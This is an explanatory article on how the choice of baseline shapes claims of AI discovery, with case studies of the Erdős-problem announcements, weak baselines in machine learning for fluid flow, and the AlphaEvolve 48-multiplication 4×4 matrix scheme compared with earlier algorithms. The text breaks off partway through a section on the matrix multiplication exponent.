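# Disputes over baselines in claims of AI discovery

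## What is a baseline, and why does a discovery claim depend on it?

A baseline is the method, object or record that a new result is compared with. The baseline for a new drug is an older drug or a placebo, for a runner it is the standing record, and for a new computer program it is the programs that already do the same job. Over the past few years, AI companies and university groups have announced that their systems discovered shorter algorithms, unknown crystals, better chip layouts and faster code for graphics processors. Each announcement relied on a comparison with a baseline, and other specialists in each field disputed the comparison, for instance by pointing to an older algorithm or a compound that had already been recorded.

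The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a baseline as an experimental control, not just a competing algorithm. A control shows what would have happened without the new component. In an AI discovery, that component is the AI system, so the control should show what people could already do, or could have done with the same effort, without it. A weak baseline makes a mediocre method look better than it is, and an unfair one can make a good method look weak.

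### Correct, new and better

The word "discovery" combines three claims. Suppose an AI system produces a procedure for multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Anyone can check the claim that the procedure is correct by working through the algebra, without a baseline. The claim that it is new concerns the prior art, meaning everything relevant that people have already published or made. The claim that it is better concerns the state of the art, meaning the best result known for an exactly specified problem on a given date. These last two claims have no meaning without a baseline.

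A result can be correct but not new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were correct, but the model had found them in the existing literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation."

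A subtler case followed in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results and wrote that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade." One result settled a long-standing question by showing that some groups (a kind of algebraic object) lack a property called soficity. Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported the complaint that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so people had been making progress all along. A mathematician, Steven Miller, separately accused the company of plagiarizing his argument about packing balls in high dimensions. OpenAI changed the sentence, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) now refers to "a long-standing open problem" and no longer claims a decade without progress. The theorem about groups was still new,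 but it was a smaller advance over earlier work than OpenAI's original wording had implied.

Novelty comes in degrees. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Epoch AI quotes, grades problems by their "contamination" with earlier work. In the most contaminated cases, the model reproduces an answer that someone has already published. In less contaminated cases, it applies or recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research.

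Computer checking has further separated correctness from originality and significance. When OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, it supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof but not whether the proof is original. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* sets out separate protocols for citations and revisions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math* and counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. They rated the significance and originality of individual theorems separately. One theorem rules out a large region where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the spacing of the prime numbers, might have been. They call its significance unprecedented but list its originality as "nothing much," with a question mark, because the proof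 makes two existing methods compatible.

Even when everyone agrees on which methods to compare, it can be hard to decide which is better. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks that rank models by their average score over many tasks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner lacked at least one property that readers take for granted, such as a lead of meaningful size or a lead that remains when a single dataset is removed.

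### One program, three comparisons

In an invented example, an AI system writes a program that finishes a task in 8 milliseconds, and three other programs do the same task. How strong the discovery claim looks can depend heavily on which of the three is the baseline.

| Baseline | Time | Result for the 8 ms program |
|---|---|---|
| A naive version, written without regard to speed | 80 ms | 10 times faster |
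| The same method after a programmer has tuned it | 10 ms | 1.25 times faster |
| A specialist library | 6 ms | a third slower |

All three rows are true, but which one matters depends on the claim. The 80 ms program is a fair baseline for the claim that AI can speed up slow code without an expert's help, since that is the code the user has. The claim that AI found a faster way to do the task than anyone had before has to be tested against the 6 ms library, and it is false. Problems arise when someone measures against the first row but announces the result as if it had been measured against the last.

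Published speedups have shrunk or reversed when the baseline was corrected. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method, and they judged that 60 of those 76 had used a weak baseline. One much-cited neural network took 0.005 seconds to compute what took the standard solver 2.2 seconds, and its developers announced a speedup of up to a thousandfold. But the solver had run on a fine grid and gave a more accurate answer. Any such solver runs faster but less accurately on a coarser grid, so even the same solver can look far faster than itself if the two runs differ in accuracy. Compared with an efficient solver set to match its accuracy,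 the network was seven times faster. Another method went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower when the comparison was corrected.

The two physicists reran the comparisons in ten articles against stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method performed better. They chose mostly prominent articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The figure of 60 out of 76 depends partly on their judgment of which solvers are efficient, but they did write to every article's authors. Of the 15 replies, seven agreed with the verdicts and six disagreed, and the physicists revised six of the 76 entries in response.

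### How AlphaEvolve finds an algorithm

Many recent claims come from code evolution, a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic test keeps the better ones. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a complete but possibly crude starting program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a function that gives each candidate program one or more numerical scores. The system prompts Google's Gemini models with earlier programs and their scores, runs and scores the edits they propose, and saves promising versions for later prompts. For matrix multiplication, the system evolved a program that searches for algorithms, and the score reflected how few multiplications those algorithms needed. One improved search program took 15 successive changes.

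The scoring function compares candidates with one another and need not contain any record of earlier results from elsewhere. The search can therefore show that the final program beats the starting program, but people make the comparison with the state of the art afterwards, by looking up the best published figure. Novikov and colleagues did this for more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known construction on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. Both percentages depend on whether the best earlier results were found, and *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's public announcement, qualifies the 75% figure with "to the best of our knowledge".

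### Seven faults

Disputes over baselines often involve one of a few faults. One is an *outdated record*, which somebody had already beaten when the new claim appeared. A claim might be measured against a 10 ms program, for instance, when a 6 ms library had come out a month before the announcement. In late 2026 a record can become outdated within weeks. Big O Speedrun, a public board of speed limits for classic computing problems, lists the classic bound, the bound an AI agent reached and the latest bound in separate columns, and marks what people or Lean have verified. Outdated records are rarely a problem where a field keeps one exact public record. For example, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Anthropic's Claude took days to beat a record that mathematicians had spent years pushing up.

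A *record from a different setting* holds under different conditions from the new result, such as different hardware, required accuracy or kinds of numbers allowed. If the library needs 6 ms on a newer chip, that does not refute the claim for the older one. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications is a record for a stated setting, and readers who overlooked the setting thought the claim was broader.

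Other faults arise when researchers run the rival methods themselves. An *undertuned baseline* is a rival method run with poor settings, so that it performs below its ability. If a researcher spends months adjusting the new method and leaves the old one on its default settings, the comparison reflects the extra tuning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a team that tried to replicate seven papers that credited reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by reward, with improving reasoning. The team did not find the improvement, because the papers had reported scores that were far too low for models without this training. Under *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, authors should describe how they trained and optimized the baselines as well as their own model. The dispute over the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that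 writes kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor), was partly about what its kernels had been compared with.

*Unequal budgets* are a related fault, but the remedy is different. The budget is the computing time, money, attempts and expert help that each method receives. A rival can have sensible settings and still lose because it had ten attempts against ten thousand, which is why *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) pits elaborate searches against simple ones under matched conditions. The cost of finding a result belongs here too. McGreivy and Hakim propose that authors report how many uses it takes for a faster method to repay what its development cost. If *C* is that cost in computing time, *t* the baseline's time per run and *s* the speedup over that baseline, the break-even number of runs is

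*N* = *C* / (*t* × (1 − 1/*s*)).

Suppose the search for the 8 ms program took ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. The program saves 72 ms per run over the naive version, so it would take 500,000 runs to make up the search time. It saves only 2 ms per run over the tuned version, which raises the number to 18 million. No number of runs would make up the search time if the alternative is the library, because the program saves no time over it.

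A *proxy measure* is a stand-in that is easier to measure than the quantity that matters, such as estimated wire length for the quality of a chip. A careful comparison can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the comparison period. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

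An *incomplete search of prior art* produced the Erdős episode, and it can happen even when people are careful. In First Proof, a test that set AI systems research problems with unpublished answers, the organizers tried the questions on language models beforehand to check that no answer was in circulation. Then a partial proof of one problem turned up on an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medalist who had contributed the problem. He had forgotten the proof was there, according to Scientific American. Automated research systems usually search a database of papers and let a language model judge whether anything comes too close. That judgment is difficult because, as the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, "nothing in math is totally without precedent." *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) points out that even human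 experts often disagree on what counts as novel.

The last fault is a *baseline outsiders cannot inspect*. Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling, and with a 23% speedup of a kernel used in training Gemini. The baselines are Google's own earlier scheduler and kernel. The savings are probably real, because Google pays for the computers and has good reason to measure properly, and the scheduling change had been in production for over a year. But nobody outside the company can find out whether the old kernel was hard to beat, so the 23% is weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve compares with a good engineer.

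### Why the comparison matters outside science

Investors use claims of AI discovery to judge what the technology will earn, and forecasters use them to predict when later advances will come. The claims also bear on how much AI can speed up AI research, and so on how quickly AI systems will improve. In the Gemini case, the kernel ran 23% faster, which cut its running time by about 19%, but the whole training run became only 1% shorter. The kernel can therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the run. The announcement includes both the 23% and the 1%. A forecaster who relies on the 23% makes the same mistake as a buyer who relies on "10 times faster" in the invented example.

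The error also tends to overstate gains. McGreivy and Hakim found that articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains than articles with weak ones. Headlines that reach investors or ministers usually do so because they are impressive, and in their sample the impressive results were the most likely to have a weak baseline.

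## Which record did the 48-multiplication algorithm break?

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. DeepMind claimed that this beat the record of 49, which follows from an algorithm the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. Critics soon replied that Shmuel Winograd had reached 48 in 1968 and that others had since reached 46. All of these counts are correct, and the dispute was over which of them to compare with AlphaEvolve's result. A less noticed paper from 2024 challenges the claim more seriously than Winograd's does.

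### Fewer multiplications, more additions

Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The schoolbook method multiplies the first number in the row by the first in the column, the second by the second and so on, then adds the results. This takes 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. For two 4×4 matrices it takes 64, because the product has 16 entries and each needs 4 multiplications.

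Strassen showed that 7 multiplications are enough in the 2×2 case. Wood (2025), in *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs*, sets out the seven products, where a₁₂ stands for the number in row 1 and column 2 of A:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₅ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

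The four entries of the answer are sums and differences of these products. For example, the top right entry is m₃ + m₄, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the same as the schoolbook result.

Strassen's original method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions instead of 4, which isn't worthwhile if the entries are single numbers. It becomes worthwhile because the entries can also be matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Strassen's formulas then require seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications by the same formulas, for a total of 49. Multiplying two 8×8 matrices this way takes 343 multiplications instead of 512, and the proportion saved grows with size.

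The tensor rank is the fewest multiplications possible in a scheme where every product has a combination of A's entries on the left and a combination of B's entries on the right, as in the seven products above. Nobody knows the tensor rank for 4×4 matrices, or even for 3×3. A scheme with 48 multiplications proves only that the 4×4 rank is at most 48.

Novikov and colleagues called their result "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting." In this setting, the scheme has to work on blocks, and its coefficients may be complex numbers, which can include a multiple of *i*, the square root of −1. The search program that AlphaEvolve evolved adjusts the coefficients of a trial scheme until the error is close to zero. The evaluation rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number to rule out schemes that were only nearly right, so the final scheme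 is exact.

### How Winograd reached 48

Winograd started from the product of one row and one column. Suppose the row is (a₁, a₂), the column is (b₁, b₂), and the aim is to find a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Winograd's trick is to add across the two matrices before multiplying:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁

The right-hand side contains the two wanted terms and two unwanted ones, a₁a₂ and b₂b₁. Subtracting the unwanted terms leaves the answer. With the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4), the product is 5 × 5 = 25. Subtracting 1 × 2 and 4 × 3 leaves 11, which is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4.

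For a single row and column, this takes three multiplications instead of two. But a₁a₂ depends only on the row, so it can be calculated once and reused for every column, and b₂b₁ can likewise be reused for every row. In the 4×4 case, each row and each column contains two pairs of numbers, so these products take 8 multiplications for the four rows and 8 for the four columns. Each of the 16 entries of the answer also needs two products that combine row and column numbers, which adds 32 multiplications and brings the total to 48.

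Waksman brought the count down to 46 in 1970. The saving comes from the corrections. Each entry of the answer uses only the sum of a row correction and a column correction, and one extra product gives that sum directly:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₁ − b₂)(a₂ − b₁) = 2(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)

For each pair of columns in A, seven such sums are enough, those for the first row and first column of the answer. The other nine follow by addition and subtraction. For instance, the sum for row 3 and column 2 is the sum for row 3 and column 1, plus the sum for row 1 and column 2, minus the sum for row 1 and column 1. Each pair of columns therefore takes 16 + 7 = 23 multiplications, and two pairs take 46. The method requires dividing by 2, which is impossible in some number systems. Rosowski later reached the same count without division. Wood gives Rosowski's general formula for multiplying an *l*×*m* matrix by an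 *m*×*n* matrix when *m* is even, which is *m*(*ln* + *l* + *n* − 1)/2. When all three sizes are 4, this is 4 × 23 / 2 = 46.

### Why those methods fail on blocks

Winograd's derivation needs the term a₂b₂, but the multiplied-out product contains b₂a₂. These are equal for numbers, which commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Matrices generally do not commute. For example, let P be the 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let Q be the 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then PQ has its only 1 in the top left corner, while QP has its only 1 in the bottom right.

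If the entries of the 4×4 matrices are themselves blocks, the formulas of Winograd, Waksman and Rosowski give wrong answers. Strassen's seven products and AlphaEvolve's 48 remain correct because they never put an entry of B to the left of an entry of A.

Both sides therefore had a point. The right baseline is 46 for someone who needs to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers once and cares only about the number of multiplications, and by that standard AlphaEvolve's method is worse. This case is realistic, since Wood describes Waksman's method as still one of the fastest practical ways to multiply small matrices. But the 46-multiplication method cannot be used repeatedly on the blocks of a large matrix, so the baseline for that purpose is 49.

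The rest of DeepMind's results suggest that it didn't choose the second baseline for being easier to beat. Novikov and colleagues list 23 multiplications as the best known count for 3×3 matrices, and AlphaEvolve only matched it. Wood notes that a 1986 algorithm for numbers that commute uses 22. DeepMind left such algorithms out of that comparison too, although doing so gained it nothing. It also used tensor rank as the measure in its earlier work on the same problem.

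### The footnote and the coverage

Novikov and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that rival algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but added that "they cannot be applied recursively to multiplying larger matrices." The footnote appears in a version of the white paper dated 16 May 2025, two days after *Nature* reported on the system. It remains unclear whether the footnote was there on the first day or was added in response to early complaints.

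The main text is less precise than the footnote. The abstract includes the qualifier "in this setting," but the introduction omits it and says that AlphaEvolve "improves Strassen (1969)'s algorithm." Later accounts went further. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the scheme a "historical breakthrough" that also holds over the real numbers, and a new method "faster than the Strassen algorithm." The claim about real numbers is wrong for AlphaEvolve's own scheme, which has complex coefficients even when the matrices are real.

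The comparison with Strassen is true in theory but easy to misread, because Strassen's algorithm had lost the record for very large matrices long before. Smirnov's scheme for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 one already did better than Strassen's when applied repeatedly. The theoretical record, which measures how the number of operations grows with matrix size, was far lower still, and OpenAI lowered it again in 2026, as Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. AlphaEvolve's improvement was specific to 4×4 matrices.

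Headlines about the system as a whole left out even more context. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to *Nature* calling AlphaEvolve a "general-purpose science AI," since it handles only problems whose solutions a program can score. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) also remarked on how much attention the step from 49 to 48 multiplications had received, and doubted that it had any practical value.

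### AlphaTensor's 47

DeepMind's AlphaTensor had already beaten 49 in 2022 with a scheme that uses 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers in this arithmetic are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Any term that appears twice vanishes, so a scheme can leave unwanted terms behind as long as they come in pairs. With ordinary numbers, those pairs would remain and make the answer wrong. Researchers often search modulo 2 because it is simpler and then try to convert what they find to whole numbers, but AlphaTensor's scheme works only where 1 + 1 = 0.

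cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update*, a blog post from October 2022, already listed counts from different settings side by side: 64 for the schoolbook method, 49 for Strassen's, 48 for Winograd's and 47 for AlphaTensor's. It noted that only Winograd's could not be applied repeatedly to blocks. It also stated that Winograd's method worked over arbitrary rings (a ring is any system in which one can add, subtract and multiply), but a reader pointed out in the comments that the multiplication has to commute. Anyone who followed the subject could have known about Winograd's 48 from 1968, and why it was in a separate category, more than two years before AlphaEvolve.

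### An earlier 48 in the same setting

The 1968 method does not undermine the claim to be first in the stated setting, but a 2024 paper might. *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (Kaporin, 2024) reports an algorithm for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Such an algorithm has 2,304 coefficients, because each of the 48 products needs 16 for its combination of the first matrix's entries, 16 for the second's and 16 for its contributions to the answer. The algorithm is correct if these coefficients satisfy 4,096 conditions, known as the Brent equations. I. E. Kaporin of the Russian Academy of Sciences used symmetries of the problem to make this system several times smaller and then solved it numerically.

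The earlier algorithm uses 48 multiplications, as AlphaEvolve's does. It has complex coefficients and works on blocks. The journal received the manuscript in March 2024, 14 months before DeepMind's announcement. Yet Novikov and colleagues gave 49 as the best known count and wrote that going below it had been an open problem for 56 years.

The difference is that AlphaEvolve's scheme is exact. A companion paper, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, cites a check that Kaporin's scheme is "exact up to the floating point tolerance," meaning that the equations balance to within a computer's rounding error. That would be convincing enough for many problems, but in matrix multiplication some sets of products can approximate the right answer as closely as anyone likes without ever reaching it. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports that 46 products are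 known to be enough for such approximations in the 4×4 case, where the best known exact scheme uses 48. When no exact version exists, the coefficients grow without limit as the error shrinks. So if Kaporin's coefficients are of moderate size, an exact scheme is almost certainly close to them.

Specialists have given AlphaEvolve most of the credit. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* names it as the first to find a 48-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers. Three French researchers who built on AlphaEvolve's result credit it in their main text and mention a "previous similar result" in a footnote. The evidence best supports the claim that AlphaEvolve found the first exact 48-multiplication scheme that works on blocks of complex numbers, which is narrower than the claim that it was the first to go below 49.

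### What a complex multiplication costs

Davis raised a different objection, about what DeepMind was counting. Most matrices in practice contain real numbers, but AlphaEvolve's scheme introduces complex numbers along the way. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. If only one of the 48 products involves two complex numbers, the total is 47 + 3 = 50 real multiplications, and if all of them do, it is 144. Both exceed Strassen's 49. Davis disclaimed any expertise in the subject, but the arithmetic is right. For real matrices multiplied once, and counting real multiplications, AlphaEvolve had not beaten the 1969 record.

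The extra work matters less in theory, because it applies only once, at the bottom of the recursion, when the blocks have shrunk to single numbers. But each level saves only one multiplication in 49. In the worst case, where every product is complex, the algorithm needs 54 levels to make up for a factor of three, which requires matrices with more than 10³² rows.

Other mathematicians soon removed the difficulty. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives an equivalent scheme whose coefficients are all ordinary fractions. It relies on the fact that any scheme can be converted into many others. One can choose fixed invertible matrices U, V and W and multiply U⁻¹AV by V⁻¹BW. The V and V⁻¹ cancel, leaving U⁻¹(AB)W, and undoing U and W recovers AB. Since the entries of U, V and W are constants, these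 conversions only scale and add, and the number of multiplications involving both A and B stays the same.

The coefficients, however, can change completely. Dumas and colleagues show, for example, that a transformation containing *i* turns the whole-number coefficients of Strassen's scheme into complex ones, although the problem doesn't require complex numbers. They asked whether AlphaEvolve's complex numbers were also unnecessary, studied the symmetries of its scheme, and found a transformation that eliminated them. By June 2025, Wood had reported that AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications could be matched without complex numbers.

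The resulting scheme works on blocks and wherever it is possible to divide by 2. The answer to Davis is therefore that real matrices can be multiplied with 48 real multiplications, one fewer than with Strassen's algorithm. The three mathematicians started from AlphaEvolve's scheme, so the machine still contributed, but they produced the result that most users would want.

| Scheme | Year | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Numbers allowed |
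|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | n/a | 64 | Yes | Any |
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | No | Any |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | Yes | Any |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | No | Any that allow division by 2 |
| Rosowski | 2019 | 46 | No | Any |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Yes | 0 and 1, modulo 2 |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | Yes | Complex, to within rounding error |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Yes | Complex |
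| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | Yes | Any that allow division by 2 |

### The other records in the table

The 4×4 case was one of 14 sizes for which Novikov and colleagues reported an improvement. Alexandre Sedoglavic, who published the rational scheme with two co-authors, keeps the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an online catalogue of the best known scheme for each size. The catalogue and related papers make it possible to check several of the other 13 reported improvements.

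For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 one, AlphaEvolve lowered the number of multiplications from 66 to 63. Dumas and colleagues give the same earlier figure of 66, and they converted this scheme to fractions as well, so the improvement looks sound. For a 4×4 matrix times a 4×8 one, the reported count fell from 98 to 96. The University of Lille catalogue obtains 96 by cutting the second matrix into two 4×4 halves and using a 48-multiplication scheme on each. The old figure of 98 is likewise twice 49. This entry is listed as a separate improvement, but it follows from the 4×4 result.

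The entry for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 one has the same problem as the 4×4 entry. Novikov and colleagues put the best known count at 33 and AlphaEvolve's at 32, but Kaporin (2024), in *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations*, had already reported 32. If Kaporin's numerical solutions count as records, three of the 14 improvements, those to 48, 96 and 32, only equalled what was available in 2024. AlphaEvolve also did not improve on the record of 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one, which the catalogue still lists under AlphaTensor's 2022 paper.

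The 4×4 record has not changed since. In November 2026 the University of Lille catalogue still listed 48, using the version with fractions. Recent work has improved other properties of the 48-multiplication schemes, such as their numerical accuracy, which was the aim of Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026). *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the additions and other operations to 204 while keeping the 48 multiplications.

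Epoch AI lists finding a scheme with 47 multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. The best proven lower bound is only 34. Failed searches are weak evidence about whether fewer than 48 multiplications are possible. In the experiments in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, 400 training runs from random starting points found no scheme with 47 multiplications, but 400 runs at 48 also found none, even though schemes with 48 exist.

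## Does a lower multiplication count make matrix multiplication faster?

A scheme with fewer multiplications can still take longer to run. The dispute over 49, 48 and 46 concerned only how many multiplications a method needs and which kinds of entries it works on. Someone choosing a method might instead count every arithmetic operation, time the program on a real chip, or ask how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large. Each measure needs a different baseline. For total operations, it is an optimized version of Strassen's algorithm. For running time, it is the standard method in a well-tuned library. For growth, it is a theoretical bound far below anything a 4×4 scheme can reach.

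### Counting the additions

On MaplePrimes, a forum for users of the algebra software Maple, John May counted 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's scheme before any optimization. Strassen's algorithm, applied twice, needed 318 before optimization and 132 after it. The count of 132 is based on 12 additions per step instead of Strassen's original 18. Using only 12 requires first converting the matrices to a special form, which takes a small amount of extra computation that the count doesn't include.

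Comparing 1,264 with 132 would be unfair to the new scheme, just as an undertuned baseline is unfair to the existing method. People had refined Strassen's algorithm for over fifty years, while AlphaEvolve's was a few days old. Many of the products in AlphaEvolve's algorithm share partial sums, which a program can calculate once and reuse. The count fell quickly as others removed the repeated calculations.

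| Method for one pair of 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Additions and similar steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen twice, unoptimized | 49 | 318 | 367 |
| Strassen twice, optimized | 49 | 132 | 181 |
| AlphaEvolve, unoptimized | 48 | 1,264 | 1,312 |
| First version with fractions (2025) | 48 | 230 | 278 |
| More accurate version (2026) | 48 | 284 | 332 |
| Version with fewest additions (2026) | 48 | 204 | 252 |

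If the entries are single numbers, the schoolbook method needs far fewer operations. Multiplications matter more when the entries are blocks, because multiplying two *m*×*m* blocks in the standard way takes 2*m* − 1 times as many operations as adding them. A matrix with 1,000 rows, split into a 4×4 grid, has blocks of 250 rows, so one block multiplication takes as many operations as 499 block additions. The best 48-multiplication version uses one fewer multiplication than Strassen's algorithm and 72 more additions, which reduces the total number of operations at that size by only 1.7%. The two methods break even at about 150 rows. With the unoptimized 1,264 additions, the break-even point would have been about 2,300 rows.

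The best known schemes for multiplying 3×3 matrices have used 23 multiplications for decades, but a series of papers has lowered the number of additions from 60 to 58, 56 and then 55. Sidebottom (2026) reached 55 in *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization*, using search tools that Anthropic's Claude wrote. That scheme uses 78 operations in total, while the schoolbook method uses 45 when the matrix entries are single numbers.

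### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers to a fixed number of digits, so each operation can introduce a small error. Fast schemes add terms and later subtract them, which can magnify those errors. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched among schemes equivalent to their earlier one, which uses fractions, for one that keeps the errors smaller.

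Whether the 48-multiplication schemes are more accurate than Strassen's algorithm depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. If the measure is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the guaranteed limit on the largest error grows as *n*^2.335 for the new version, *n*^2.628 for the earlier one and *n*^2.772 for Strassen's algorithm. If the measure is the largest single entry, the limit grows slightly more slowly for Strassen's algorithm, as *n*^3.585 against *n*^3.605. These limits describe the worst case. In tests on random matrices, the new version was more accurate than the earlier fast methods. It uses 54 more additions and similar steps than the 2025 version, so the most accurate 48-multiplication scheme is not the one with the fewest operations.

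### Why libraries keep the schoolbook method

The best 48-multiplication version needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method on any matrix with more than about 22 rows, and 24% fewer at 1,000 rows. But May says Maple generally doesn't use any of these schemes, because the standard method with well-organized memory access is usually the fastest.

A lower multiplication count may not make matrix multiplication faster, partly because many processors can perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. The schoolbook method's 112 operations for multiplying two 4×4 matrices then take only 64 instructions. Fast schemes add entries before they multiply, and those additions take separate instructions.

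Moving data also takes time, which an operation count leaves out. A tuned library cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units, and does as much work as possible on each tile before fetching the next. A fast scheme first has to add whole blocks together and store the sums, which moves more data to and from the slower main memory.

DeepMind took account of this in 2022, when it also had AlphaTensor search for schemes that ran quickly on a particular chip. Communications of the ACM's *Better Algorithms through Faster Math* reports speedups of up to 20% on Nvidia's V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2 but does not give the baseline. According to DeepMind's announcement, the new schemes were 10 to 20% faster than the algorithms commonly used on the same hardware, which in practice means the standard method. That is the right baseline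 for a user but a weaker one for judging AlphaTensor's contribution, because Strassen's 1969 algorithm can also beat the standard method on large matrices, and did so by a smaller margin in DeepMind's tests.

These timings did not use the 47-multiplication scheme, because it works only modulo 2. Alhussein Fawzi, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that the result "isn't the same as embedding these algorithms on real world systems," and called it a proof of concept. AlphaEvolve sped up Google's own matrix multiplication kernel by finding a better way to cut matrices into tiles, not by using the 48-multiplication scheme.

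### What the exponent measures

The exponent ω is the smallest power of *n* that describes how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows when multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices. A 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications gives an upper bound on ω. Each time the number of rows grows by a factor of 4, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48, so the total number of operations grows as *n* to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.792. Strassen's algorithm gives log₂ 7, or about 2.807. Additions affect only the constant in front of the power, so a scheme with 1,264 additions has the same exponent as one with 204.

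AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme was not close to the record for the matrix multiplication exponent, where the best bound in May 2025 was about 2.3713. A 4×4 scheme would need 26 or fewer multiplications to beat that, but the proven lower bound is 34, so no 4×4 scheme can set the record.

A scheme that sets a new record for one matrix size can still have a worse exponent than Strassen's. In 2022 AlphaTensor lowered the multiplication count for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, but a 5×5 scheme needs 91 or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explained. Within days, two researchers in Austria, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, fed AlphaTensor's scheme into a conventional search and reached 95 after a few seconds of computing.

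### The exponent record in 2026

Between 1990 and 2025 the best upper bound on ω fell from 2.3755 to 2.3713. Every improvement in that period used the laser method, which turns the problem into an optimization over many parameters. Any valid choice of parameters proves a bound, so finding better parameters lowers it.

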